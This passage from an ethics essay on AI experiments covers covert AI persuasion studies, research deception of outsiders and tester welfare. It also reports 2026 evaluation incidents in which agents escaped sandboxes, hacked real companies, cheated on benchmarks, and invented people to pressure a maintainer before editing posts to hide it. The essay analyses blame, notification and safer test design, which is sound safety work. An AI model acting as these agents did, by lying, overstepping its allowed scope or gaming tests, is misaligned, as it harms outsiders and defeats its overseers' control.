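Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, and the ethics committee said it would consult online communities before future experiments. That reform is useful, but an ethics committee should also be able to stop a study. Reviews of online research are often weak or missing. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*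 cites a 2021 finding that 13.9% of the examined studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review. Arguing with people online is usually more intrusive than reading their public posts, so at least the studies that do it should need approval.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, also hid an AI's persuasive aim. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without saying that it was trying to persuade. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

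Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The hidden persuasion probably had less effect because people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so it had few chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a political argument.

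This study has a much stronger case than the Zurich one that it needed deception. Researchers cannot measure hidden persuasion after telling people about it, and a staged conversation would not show how often the subject comes up. The small effect is a poor defence, however, because nobody knew beforehand that it would be small. An ethics board would have had to consider that eight weeks of covert argument might change people's views a great deal.

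The ethical problem also has little to do with the size of the effect. The open conversation changed far more minds, yet it is easier to defend because the people in it could tell what the chatbot was doing and argue back. Someone whose view shifts very slightly because of a hidden campaign has more to complain about than someone who is persuaded by a strong argument.

Consent therefore explains much of the difference between the two experiments, provided that it covers the deception. People who agree to use a study's chatbot for eight weeks know that it is a chatbot, which the Reddit users did not. But they haven't thereby agreed to let it covertly argue against them. For that, they need to have accepted in advance that the researchers might mislead them. Afterwards, they need to be told which policy the chatbot argued about and be allowed to withdraw their data. If the researchers skipped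 those steps, the study would share the Zurich experiment's main fault, though with less at stake.

Some of the difference would remain even if consent were equal. Suppose every member of r/ChangeMyView had agreed to occasional undisclosed AI comments. An AI that pretended to be a rape survivor to win an argument would still be exploiting people's sympathy, and few members would have had that in mind when they agreed. The economic policy study didn't need anything similar, and it didn't use a community that volunteers had spent years building.

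### People who never joined a study

Some people become part of an AI test because they happen to answer a message. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model sought help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

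Deceiving the worker did very little harm, but there was also little need for it. GPT-4 could not operate the website, so a researcher carried out its instructions and could have chosen not to send its reply. The important finding was that the model would lie to get help, and the researcher knew this as soon as the model wrote the reply. Sending it showed only that one worker believed the lie. The researcher could have learned nearly as much by having a colleague play the worker, or by hiring a worker for a study and telling them about the deception afterwards.

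In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, used false names to send deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They were testing whether an attacker could introduce weaknesses into open-source software this way. When a maintainer seemed ready to accept a patch, the researchers pointed out the flaw. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects.

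The board's decision looks wrong, since the study measured whether particular people would notice a trick. The maintainers spent time on worthless patches without having agreed to it. After the dispute became public in April 2021, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, barred contributions from the whole university, and developers had to recheck hundreds of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The Linux Foundation's advisory board investigated and found that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, so the direct risk to users was small. But the study still used up the time and goodwill of people who mostly had no obligation to the researchers.

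Wu and Lu explained that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. That is a good reason not to warn each reviewer, but they could still have asked someone else. Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails get approval from a manager, who keeps the date secret. Wu and Lu could have asked a few Linux project leaders to approve a test at some point over the next year and to make sure that no flawed patch reached users. The reviewers would still not have consented individually, but someone who knew their interests could have refused.

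Tests of AI agents can involve far more people without anyone planning it. AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, gives a group of agents their own computers, email accounts and broad goals. In late 2025 its agents sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists. The organisers reported that most of the emails contained errors or falsehoods, and that the agents had made up most of the addresses. At Christmas, an agent given the goal of performing random acts of kindness sent an unsolicited thank-you message to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious, and the organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

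An unwanted thank-you note does trivial harm, and requiring an ethics board for it would be silly. The experiment is still objectionable because it could easily have avoided that harm. A person could have approved each message to a stranger, or volunteers could have signed up to receive the messages. Deleting a bad email takes seconds, but a journalist could spend an afternoon checking an invented story, and the total bother grows as more people run such experiments.

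### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes consent a legal condition for some tests outside the laboratory. Article 60 covers the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. A developer that wants to test one on real people before putting it on the market must first submit a plan to the national authority for approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The developer must also register the test, have qualified people oversee it and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The test may last six months and may be extended once for up to another six. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

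Under Article 61, participants must learn the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration before joining, along with any inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They may refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and Article 60 lets those who leave demand that their personal data be deleted. The developer must date and document their consent and give each participant a copy.

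The only exception is for police, who may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards. These rules are stricter than the American approach because they give ethics boards no general power to waive consent for low-risk deception. For example, an employer couldn't test a new hiring system on real applicants without telling them until afterwards.

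Both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU has agreed to delay the main obligations for Annex III systems until December 2027, but that delay concerns a different chapter of the Act.

The rules would give little protection to most of the people in the earlier cases. They cover temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, and protect the people who participate. A stranger whose server an agent attacks isn't a participant, and a test that deliberately makes an agent misbehave isn't testing it for its intended purpose. Annex III includes systems meant to influence how people vote, so it might cover a chatbot built for political persuasion, but probably not a general chatbot that argues about economic policy.

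### The people who do the testing

Testers usually know roughly what the work involves. Some spend their days inventing ways to make a model produce threats, racist abuse or advice for abusers, and reading the results. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, found little research on how this work affects people. One study of workers who handle harmful content for AI companies found that red-teamers, content moderators and data labellers face similar psychological difficulties.

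Researchers know much more about content moderators, who remove disturbing posts from social media. Some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and problems can continue long after they leave the job. In a 2024 survey of 213 moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues, more than a quarter had moderate or severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material more often tended to report more distress. A survey taken at one moment can't prove that the material caused the distress, but combined with research on police officers, journalists and others who deal with trauma, it makes a causal link likely.

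Red-teaming may also do harm that content moderation does not. Moderators react to what other people post, whereas red-teamers have to think like a harasser or a trafficker, and they are more successful the worse the output gets. Gillespie and colleagues describe a risk of "moral injury", distress at having violated one's own moral code, and compare it with the loss of self that some undercover police officers experience. How common this is among red-teamers is unknown. Someone who spends one afternoon trying to get bad dietary advice from a meal planner is presumably at little risk.

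Organisers have offered testers content warnings, breaks, mood checks, a choice of topics and the right to opt out. These measures are sensible, but there is hardly any evidence on how well they work for red-teamers. The better evidence again comes from content moderators. In a 2019 experiment on live content review at Google, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan found that showing images in black and white reduced their emotional impact, while blurring them completely made the work difficult. Showing images in black and white could also help people who test image generators, but it doesn't help testers who have to read disturbing text. Talking to colleagues who do the same work seems to help too, and confidentiality agreements make it harder to talk to anyone else.

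Consent protects testers less than it appears to. Employees may be unable to refuse an assignment, and contract workers may fear getting less work if they opt out of the worst material. People also can't predict very well how they will feel after three months. Testers should therefore be able to withdraw consent at any point without losing pay. Higher pay is fair compensation for unpleasant work, but it doesn't treat an injury, and it makes the work especially hard to refuse for people who need the money.

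Providing a therapist is not enough. Gillespie and colleagues note that people may avoid therapy because of stigma, pressure to meet targets or fear for their jobs, yet the organisers of one public event took nobody's using the on-call therapists as a sign that it had been safe. An employer that wanted to know whether the work had harmed its testers would follow up with them, including those who had left, and have somebody independent collect the answers so that the employer couldn't use them against anyone.

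The most reliable protection is to reduce how much of the material people see. An AI can generate most of the attacks and sort the results, leaving people to check a sample. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining workers less visible and reduce funding for their care. This could happen, particularly if the AI handles the easy cases and leaves a few people with only the worst ones. A company can prevent that by limiting each person's exposure as well as the total.

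### Whether the tested system can be wronged

Evaluators routinely deceive AI models. They tell a model that its developer plans to replace it, or that a simulated company is real. Some tests also subject the model to prolonged abuse. Such treatment wrongs the model only if it has interests, and nobody knows whether any current model does.

That uncertainty is a reason for caution. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should begin to assess their systems and prepare. Evaluators may also repeat the same scenario thousands of times, so if a single run were bad for the model, the total harm could be large. Some precautions take little effort. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations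 with persistently abusive users, after Claude Opus 4 showed what looked like distress in testing.

The case against giving up deceptive tests is that a model's apparent distress is poor evidence of real distress. Models learn from human writing, in which people react to threats and insults with fear or anger, so a model could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. Developers can also train a model to affirm or deny that it has feelings, so neither answer is reliable. Giving up deceptive tests would also harm people, because evaluators who had to tell a model whenever a network was simulated could not find out how it behaves when it believes the network is real.

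Even if models feel nothing, developers have another reason to limit deception, because they may one day want a model to believe them, for example when they promise not to punish it for reporting a fault in itself. Lukas Finnveden, in *Being honest with AIs* (2025), suggests reserving a marker for statements that the developer guarantees to be true. Evaluators could still use invented scenarios, as long as they never put the marker on a false statement.

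At present, the chance that a test wrongs a model justifies little beyond easy precautions. For example, an evaluator has no good reason to run an abusive conversation 10,000 times if 500 runs would answer the question. But suppose an evaluator refused to let a model believe that a simulated hospital network was real, and so failed to learn that the model would attack a real one. The evaluator would be putting patients at risk to spare the model a harm that may not exist.

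## The 2026 tests that reached outsiders

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents under test broke into several companies' computers and tried to trick people who had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the main incidents between 21 July and 4 August. In each case the evaluator had turned off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking and had asked the agent to hack a practice target, not a real company.

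A test like this can go wrong because the evaluator knowingly chose a risky method or carried out a safe one badly, or because the AI system exceeded its instructions. These faults need different remedies. For example, retraining the model does not fix a badly sealed sandbox.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July the AI hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that its staff had contained the intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, mainly a research model it never meant to release. The models had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find a hidden answer by exploiting a software flaw.

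OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, where they could only install software through a service that OpenAI hosted. It had tested the sandbox and expected it to contain them. It did not run the monitors it used on much of its other work, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), OpenAI concedes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

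The company already had reason to doubt the sandbox. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and noticed agents reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, then closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not know that the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

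OpenAI let outsiders investigate what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers six days' work at the company's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They carried on for days because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

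The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used four accounts on four other services. Some recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it took this as permission. A few refused to take part.

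Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned its internal systems, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face a day later. A smaller company without a good security team might have learned of the break-in only when OpenAI told it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help, but added in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

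### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. All three took place in test environments that belonged to Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run security tests.

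The test machines were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic thought it had chosen sealed tests, and it told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the runs live, although a single run could involve more than a day of continuous work.

In the incident with the most serious impact, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. In another, the malicious software that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public code library stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials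 from that system to reach others at the company. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic discovered the incidents only by searching for them, and its first search missed one. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found runs that the search had skipped. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

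A mistake in Irregular's test environment also exposed outsiders to an OpenAI model. On 29 July the contractor told OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test. According to OpenAI (2026), the model had been told that it had no internet access, and the invented target again shared its name with a real site.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI asked its agents to break into a simulated network and deliberately gave them open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. From 25 to 28 July it ran the task 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

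In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to other real people. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was small and depended on someone being careful.

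AISI found no resulting real-world harm. That may be true of harm to computers, but the maintainer still had to deal with invented people trying to deceive them. Linux maintainers made a similar complaint after reviewing deliberately flawed patches from University of Minnesota researchers. The main difference is that the Minnesota researchers planned the deception and AISI did not.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models. It concedes in its report that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This mistake is easy to make because people usually approve a test design, but the danger depends largely on which model is tested. With internet access, a much stronger agent can attack somebody in a test where a weak one may only waste time, even though the paperwork looks the same.

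On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. But the activity had begun up to three days earlier, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older records for similar behaviour.

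### How Anthropic changed its judgement

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. On this account, the models attacked real companies because they believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on its own.

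Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of this. The company now thinks it was wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based mainly on what Claude had said it believed. One reason was that Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking in the replays that gave it clearer signs that the setting was real.

Other checks counted against Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of its internal activity provided further, but weak, evidence against the claim.

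The other two models need different explanations. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and assumed that attacking it was part of the task. When Anthropic replayed its record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of its replays.

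Anthropic now blames the incidents on two model habits: interpreting evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and pressing on with a task even when that could hurt someone. It still thinks that properly sealed environments would have prevented the incidents. Both explanations can be true, in which case Anthropic needs to fix both the test environments and the models' behaviour.

A developer has an interest in blaming the test set-up, since a network connection is easier to fix than a model it has already sold. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose quickly and had done only a preliminary analysis, and the public correction makes that fairly believable. But the company could have disclosed just as quickly by describing what the models did and leaving the question of what they believed for later.

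Two further studies came out on 23 October, this time about the AISI incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked in simulated versions of the test, even where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They saw similar results in other developers' models. In the other study, Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the original record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been unusually reckless, though not the only model to behave this way.

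### Whose fault it was

AISI's use of open internet access is the clearest example of evaluators knowingly choosing a risky method, although AISI underestimated the danger. A rule excluding tests above a set level of risk to outsiders would have stopped this one only if somebody had updated the risk estimate for the newer models.

The method for the tests at Irregular was safe but badly carried out. An ethics board that read the plan would have seen a sealed simulation and reasonably approved it. Rejecting dangerous plans does not protect outsiders when the actual machines differ from the plan, so someone also has to check the machines.

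OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The sandbox was a sensible choice, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about, so some of this was bad luck. But one part of the company had seen agents reach the internet in May, and the people who responded to the July outage did not understand what that meant. Nobody seems to have knowingly accepted the risk to Hugging Face, but the company had enough information to see it, which makes this a worse failure of execution than an unnoticed misconfiguration.

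Models exceeded their instructions in all three places, but more clearly in some than in others. AISI's prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, so deceiving a software maintainer was plainly out of scope. The prompts in Irregular's tests did not say where the agent could look. Opus 4.7 made a somewhat understandable mistake when it attacked a real company with the same name as its target, but it should still have stopped when it saw signs that the company was real.

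Calling this the model's fault identifies a defect in the model but doesn't clear people of blame. An evaluator who runs a hacking test is measuring how well an agent can break into systems, and can hardly call it unforeseeable when the agent breaks into the wrong one. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". By that standard, when a model reaches an outsider, an evaluator has nearly always made a mistake too.

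Hopeless tasks contributed to the problems at all three organisations. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Several of Anthropic's runs went wrong after the model could not reach its intended target. At AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Hopeless tasks cannot be the full explanation, since other AISI agents had everything they needed and still went outside the permitted limits. Still, giving a persistent agent an impossible task and no way to stop makes such behaviour more likely.

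### Later disclosures and outside reviews

More disclosures followed those of the summer, and not all involved planned tests. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI had also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally. Kumari mentions a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark model.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes two cases involving public bodies. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip for Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. In the other case, the research organisation Transluce found that agents had made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts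 to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Transluce thought the activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute it to them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

The Philadelphia tip did little damage, but a false lead in a murder case could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The tip also came from a routine task that few people would think to send to an ethics board, so evaluators who worry only about hacking tests will miss cases like this.

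The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Most such lists probably undercount incidents, and they are a poor way to compare organisations. Anthropic had four known incidents partly because it searched hundreds of millions of records, while a developer that never searches can truthfully say it knows of none. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

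Independent findings on the other incidents have taken longer. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR broad access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. On 5 November, METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. As of early December 2026, findings from that investigation do not appear to be public. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its case.

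### Telling the people affected

An evaluator whose agent has broken into somebody's computer should tell the owner quickly, because the owner may still be in danger. Stolen passwords keep working until the owner changes them. If the owner is a company and the agent copied its customers' data, the company cannot warn those customers until it knows.

| Incident | Activity began | Evaluator found it | Outsiders told |
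|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10 July | 19 to 20 July | By 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April, for the earliest | 24 July | Two by 30 July, the third by 9 September |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September |
| AISI and GitHub users | 25 July | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August |

Most of these delays look reasonable when measured from discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday. AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the software project, within a week.

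The delays look much worse when measured from the start of the activity, which is what matters to the victim. The victim of Anthropic's earliest incident in the July disclosure waited about three months, and the victims of the January incident waited at least six. The evaluators did not know about the incidents during that time, but they could have known if they had read the records of their own tests. Prompt notification therefore depends mostly on monitoring, and an evaluator's promise to notify outsiders as soon as it learns of a problem means very little if it seldom checks for problems.

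A weekend's delay is also hard to justify when someone else's credentials have been exposed. The evaluator need only list in the first message which systems an agent entered, when, and which passwords to change, and can work out later why it happened. When the evaluator does not know whom to contact, as with the third organisation in Anthropic's July report, a national computer security agency may be able to help.

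Evaluators should warn one another too. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it until 3 August. Other evaluators could have been running the same model with open internet access during those six days.

Official guidance can be criticized for overlooking victims. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, the US agencies' October guidance on incident response defines an incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the policies or controls an operator uses to set an agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The definition concerns the operator's control and does not mention harm to outsiders. Read literally, it might not cover Irregular's tests, which led to real break-ins, because the prompts set no limits on where to search and the internet connection was already open.

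A bill in the US Senate has a similar gap. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report, within 72 hours, any security incident that poses an acute national security risk. An attack on a small firm's customer database would rarely qualify. A better rule would start the reporting period whenever an evaluator has good reason to think its agent entered an outsider's system, and would require the evaluator to notify both the outsider and the government.

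### Repair and public disclosure

Evaluators owe the outsiders they affect more than notice. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and contacted the users involved. OpenAI helped Hugging Face to investigate, reported the software flaws to the vendor and gave Hugging Face access to its restricted security tools. Anthropic said in July that it was working on repairs with the two organisations it had reached.

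This help is useful, but it does not cover the cost. Hugging Face's staff had contained the intrusion and begun reconstructing it before OpenAI got in touch. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident mentions paying for that work, and Anthropic's July account does not mention compensation. Access to a developer's products is a poor substitute for money, since it may benefit the developer as much as the victim. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive may not have lost any money, but is owed an explanation and an apology.

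The public also has a claim to know. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and any test designer can now watch for made-up company names that match real ones. But publication can conflict with the victims' interests. Anthropic released a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 incident and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. This seems right, because a company that an agent hacked should not also have its weaknesses published for others to learn from. An evaluator can usually describe its own mistakes in full without naming the victim or explaining how the attack worked.

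### Who is liable

The Record, a security news site, reported that the disclosures had raised questions, including about liability. Criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to these incidents because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act are aimed mainly at people who intend to enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and nobody can prosecute a model. The legal position could change if an evaluator let a test continue after learning that its agents were attacking outsiders.

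A civil claim for negligence is more promising, but the victim would have to show that the evaluator failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. Carelessness is probably easiest to show when someone has carried out a safe method badly, for example by failing to check an internet connection, because that mistake is simple to explain to a court. An evaluator that deliberately chose open internet access could reply, as AISI does in its report, that such choices were common practice, which is relevant but not decisive. In a well-known 1932 case, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be careless.

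An evaluator's argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do is weaker now than it was in June 2026. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

The harder problem is that much of what these victims lost was probably staff time. Courts in Britain and the US are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, so a victim could prove that an evaluator was negligent and still recover nothing.

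When a contractor is involved, the victim also has to work out whom to sue. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs to its testing as if it alone were responsible. It would be sensible to treat compensation the same way. The victim could then claim from the developer, which could split the bill with Irregular under their contract.

There is a good case for making evaluators pay for the damage their agents do to outsiders, even if no one was careless. Many American courts already apply roughly this rule to blasting with explosives. The evaluator chooses the method and benefits from the results, while the outsider hasn't agreed to the test. An evaluator that expected to pay would also have a financial reason to take outsiders' losses seriously before testing.

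The main objection is that such a rule could stop useful testing. A large developer can absorb the cost of a break-in, but a university group or a small nonprofit might give up security tests altogether, and a dangerous model could then reach the public after fewer people had examined it. Requiring developers to insure outside evaluators who test their models under agreed conditions would solve much of this problem. Evaluators who test a model without the developer's agreement would still need another source of insurance.

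## Choosing among the permitted designs

An evaluator who has ruled out the impermissible tests may still have many designs to choose from. A hacking test, for instance, can give the agent more or less internet access, keep or remove its safeguards, and run ten times or a thousand. Each setting affects how realistic the test is and how likely it is to harm someone outside it. The settings interact, so one that is harmless in one design can be reckless in another.

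### Internet access

Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read about known flaws and look up their targets, so testing an agent offline may make it look weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands. AISI allowed internet access in its July test partly for this reason. The risk is that an agent with open access can reach strangers as easily as download sites.

An evaluator can also choose a design between the two extremes. One option is to copy useful websites onto a local server, which is safe but leaves the agent with old information. Another is an allowlist, which names the only addresses the agent may contact. But most allowlists for an agent that needs software would include GitHub, where AISI's agent tried to deceive a maintainer. The evaluator therefore has to limit what the agent can do on a site as well as which sites it can visit. If AISI's agents had been able to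 download files but not log in, post or upload, they could still have fetched their tools, and the worst of the incident probably wouldn't have happened.

None of these barriers is certain to hold. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through the one service they could use to install software. Any connections an evaluator allows are likely ways out, so they need the most checking.

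### Safeguards on or off

Evaluators turn safeguards off to learn the most a model can do, and filters that block hacking would ruin a hacking test. But without those filters, nothing in the product stops the agent from hacking a stranger's systems. The evaluator can replace them with a filter that checks an action's target instead of its type, allowing attacks on the practice network and blocking the same attacks anywhere else. The test loses almost no realism as long as the agent stays within scope.

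Switching off the safeguards and giving the agent open internet access at the same time needs a stronger justification than doing either alone. AISI points out that the public can't get the models that way, so the test is mostly relevant to a stolen model, a successful jailbreak or a model with published weights. Those are serious threats, but an evaluator can learn a good deal about them from two safer tests. One switches the safeguards off but limits internet access to downloads, and the other keeps the safeguards on and allows wider access. The evaluator would still have to guess how much more dangerous the agent would be with wider access and no safeguards.

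### Instructions on scope

Telling an agent which systems it may access takes little effort and barely reduces the test's realism, because human security testers get such instructions too. AISI's prompt listed some forbidden systems, but it didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear with earlier models that such instructions were necessary.

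Instructions help, but not enough. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation, just as it was about to submit its malicious code, and edited the notes it used to remember its earlier work. When they added 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real, the model continued its attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Evaluators would normally put the prohibition in the prompt instead, where it might work better.

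The instructions also have to be true. In Irregular's tests, the prompts said the machines were offline when they were not. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that a contract can define the scope correctly while the test environment is wrong.

Evaluators can't test whether an agent respects unstated limits if they tell it what those limits are. They should run this test in simulation, where a reckless agent can't hurt anyone.

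### Tasks with a permitted solution

Evaluators need hard tasks because easy ones can't distinguish between strong models. But hopeless tasks contributed to the 2026 incidents, so AISI now checks that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks needn't make the tasks easier, because the person who builds a practice network chooses where to put the flaw and can confirm that the route works even if no model has found it.

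Impossible tasks are useful for showing whether an agent admits defeat or cheats. This is worth studying because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Such tasks are safe only where an agent that breaks the rules can't reach anyone outside the test.

### Live monitoring

Monitoring doesn't change the task, so it keeps the test more realistic than cutting the agent off would. But a monitor that only raises an alarm may be too slow, because an agent can do damage before anyone responds. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic has introduced a monitor that intervenes when a model tries to escape a test environment, probes it aggressively or unexpectedly gets online. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

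Even a very good monitor will miss some attacks. Suppose 21% of runs would go wrong without a monitor, and the monitor stops 95% of those. About 1% of runs would still go wrong, and over 43 runs the chance of at least one going wrong would be 36%.

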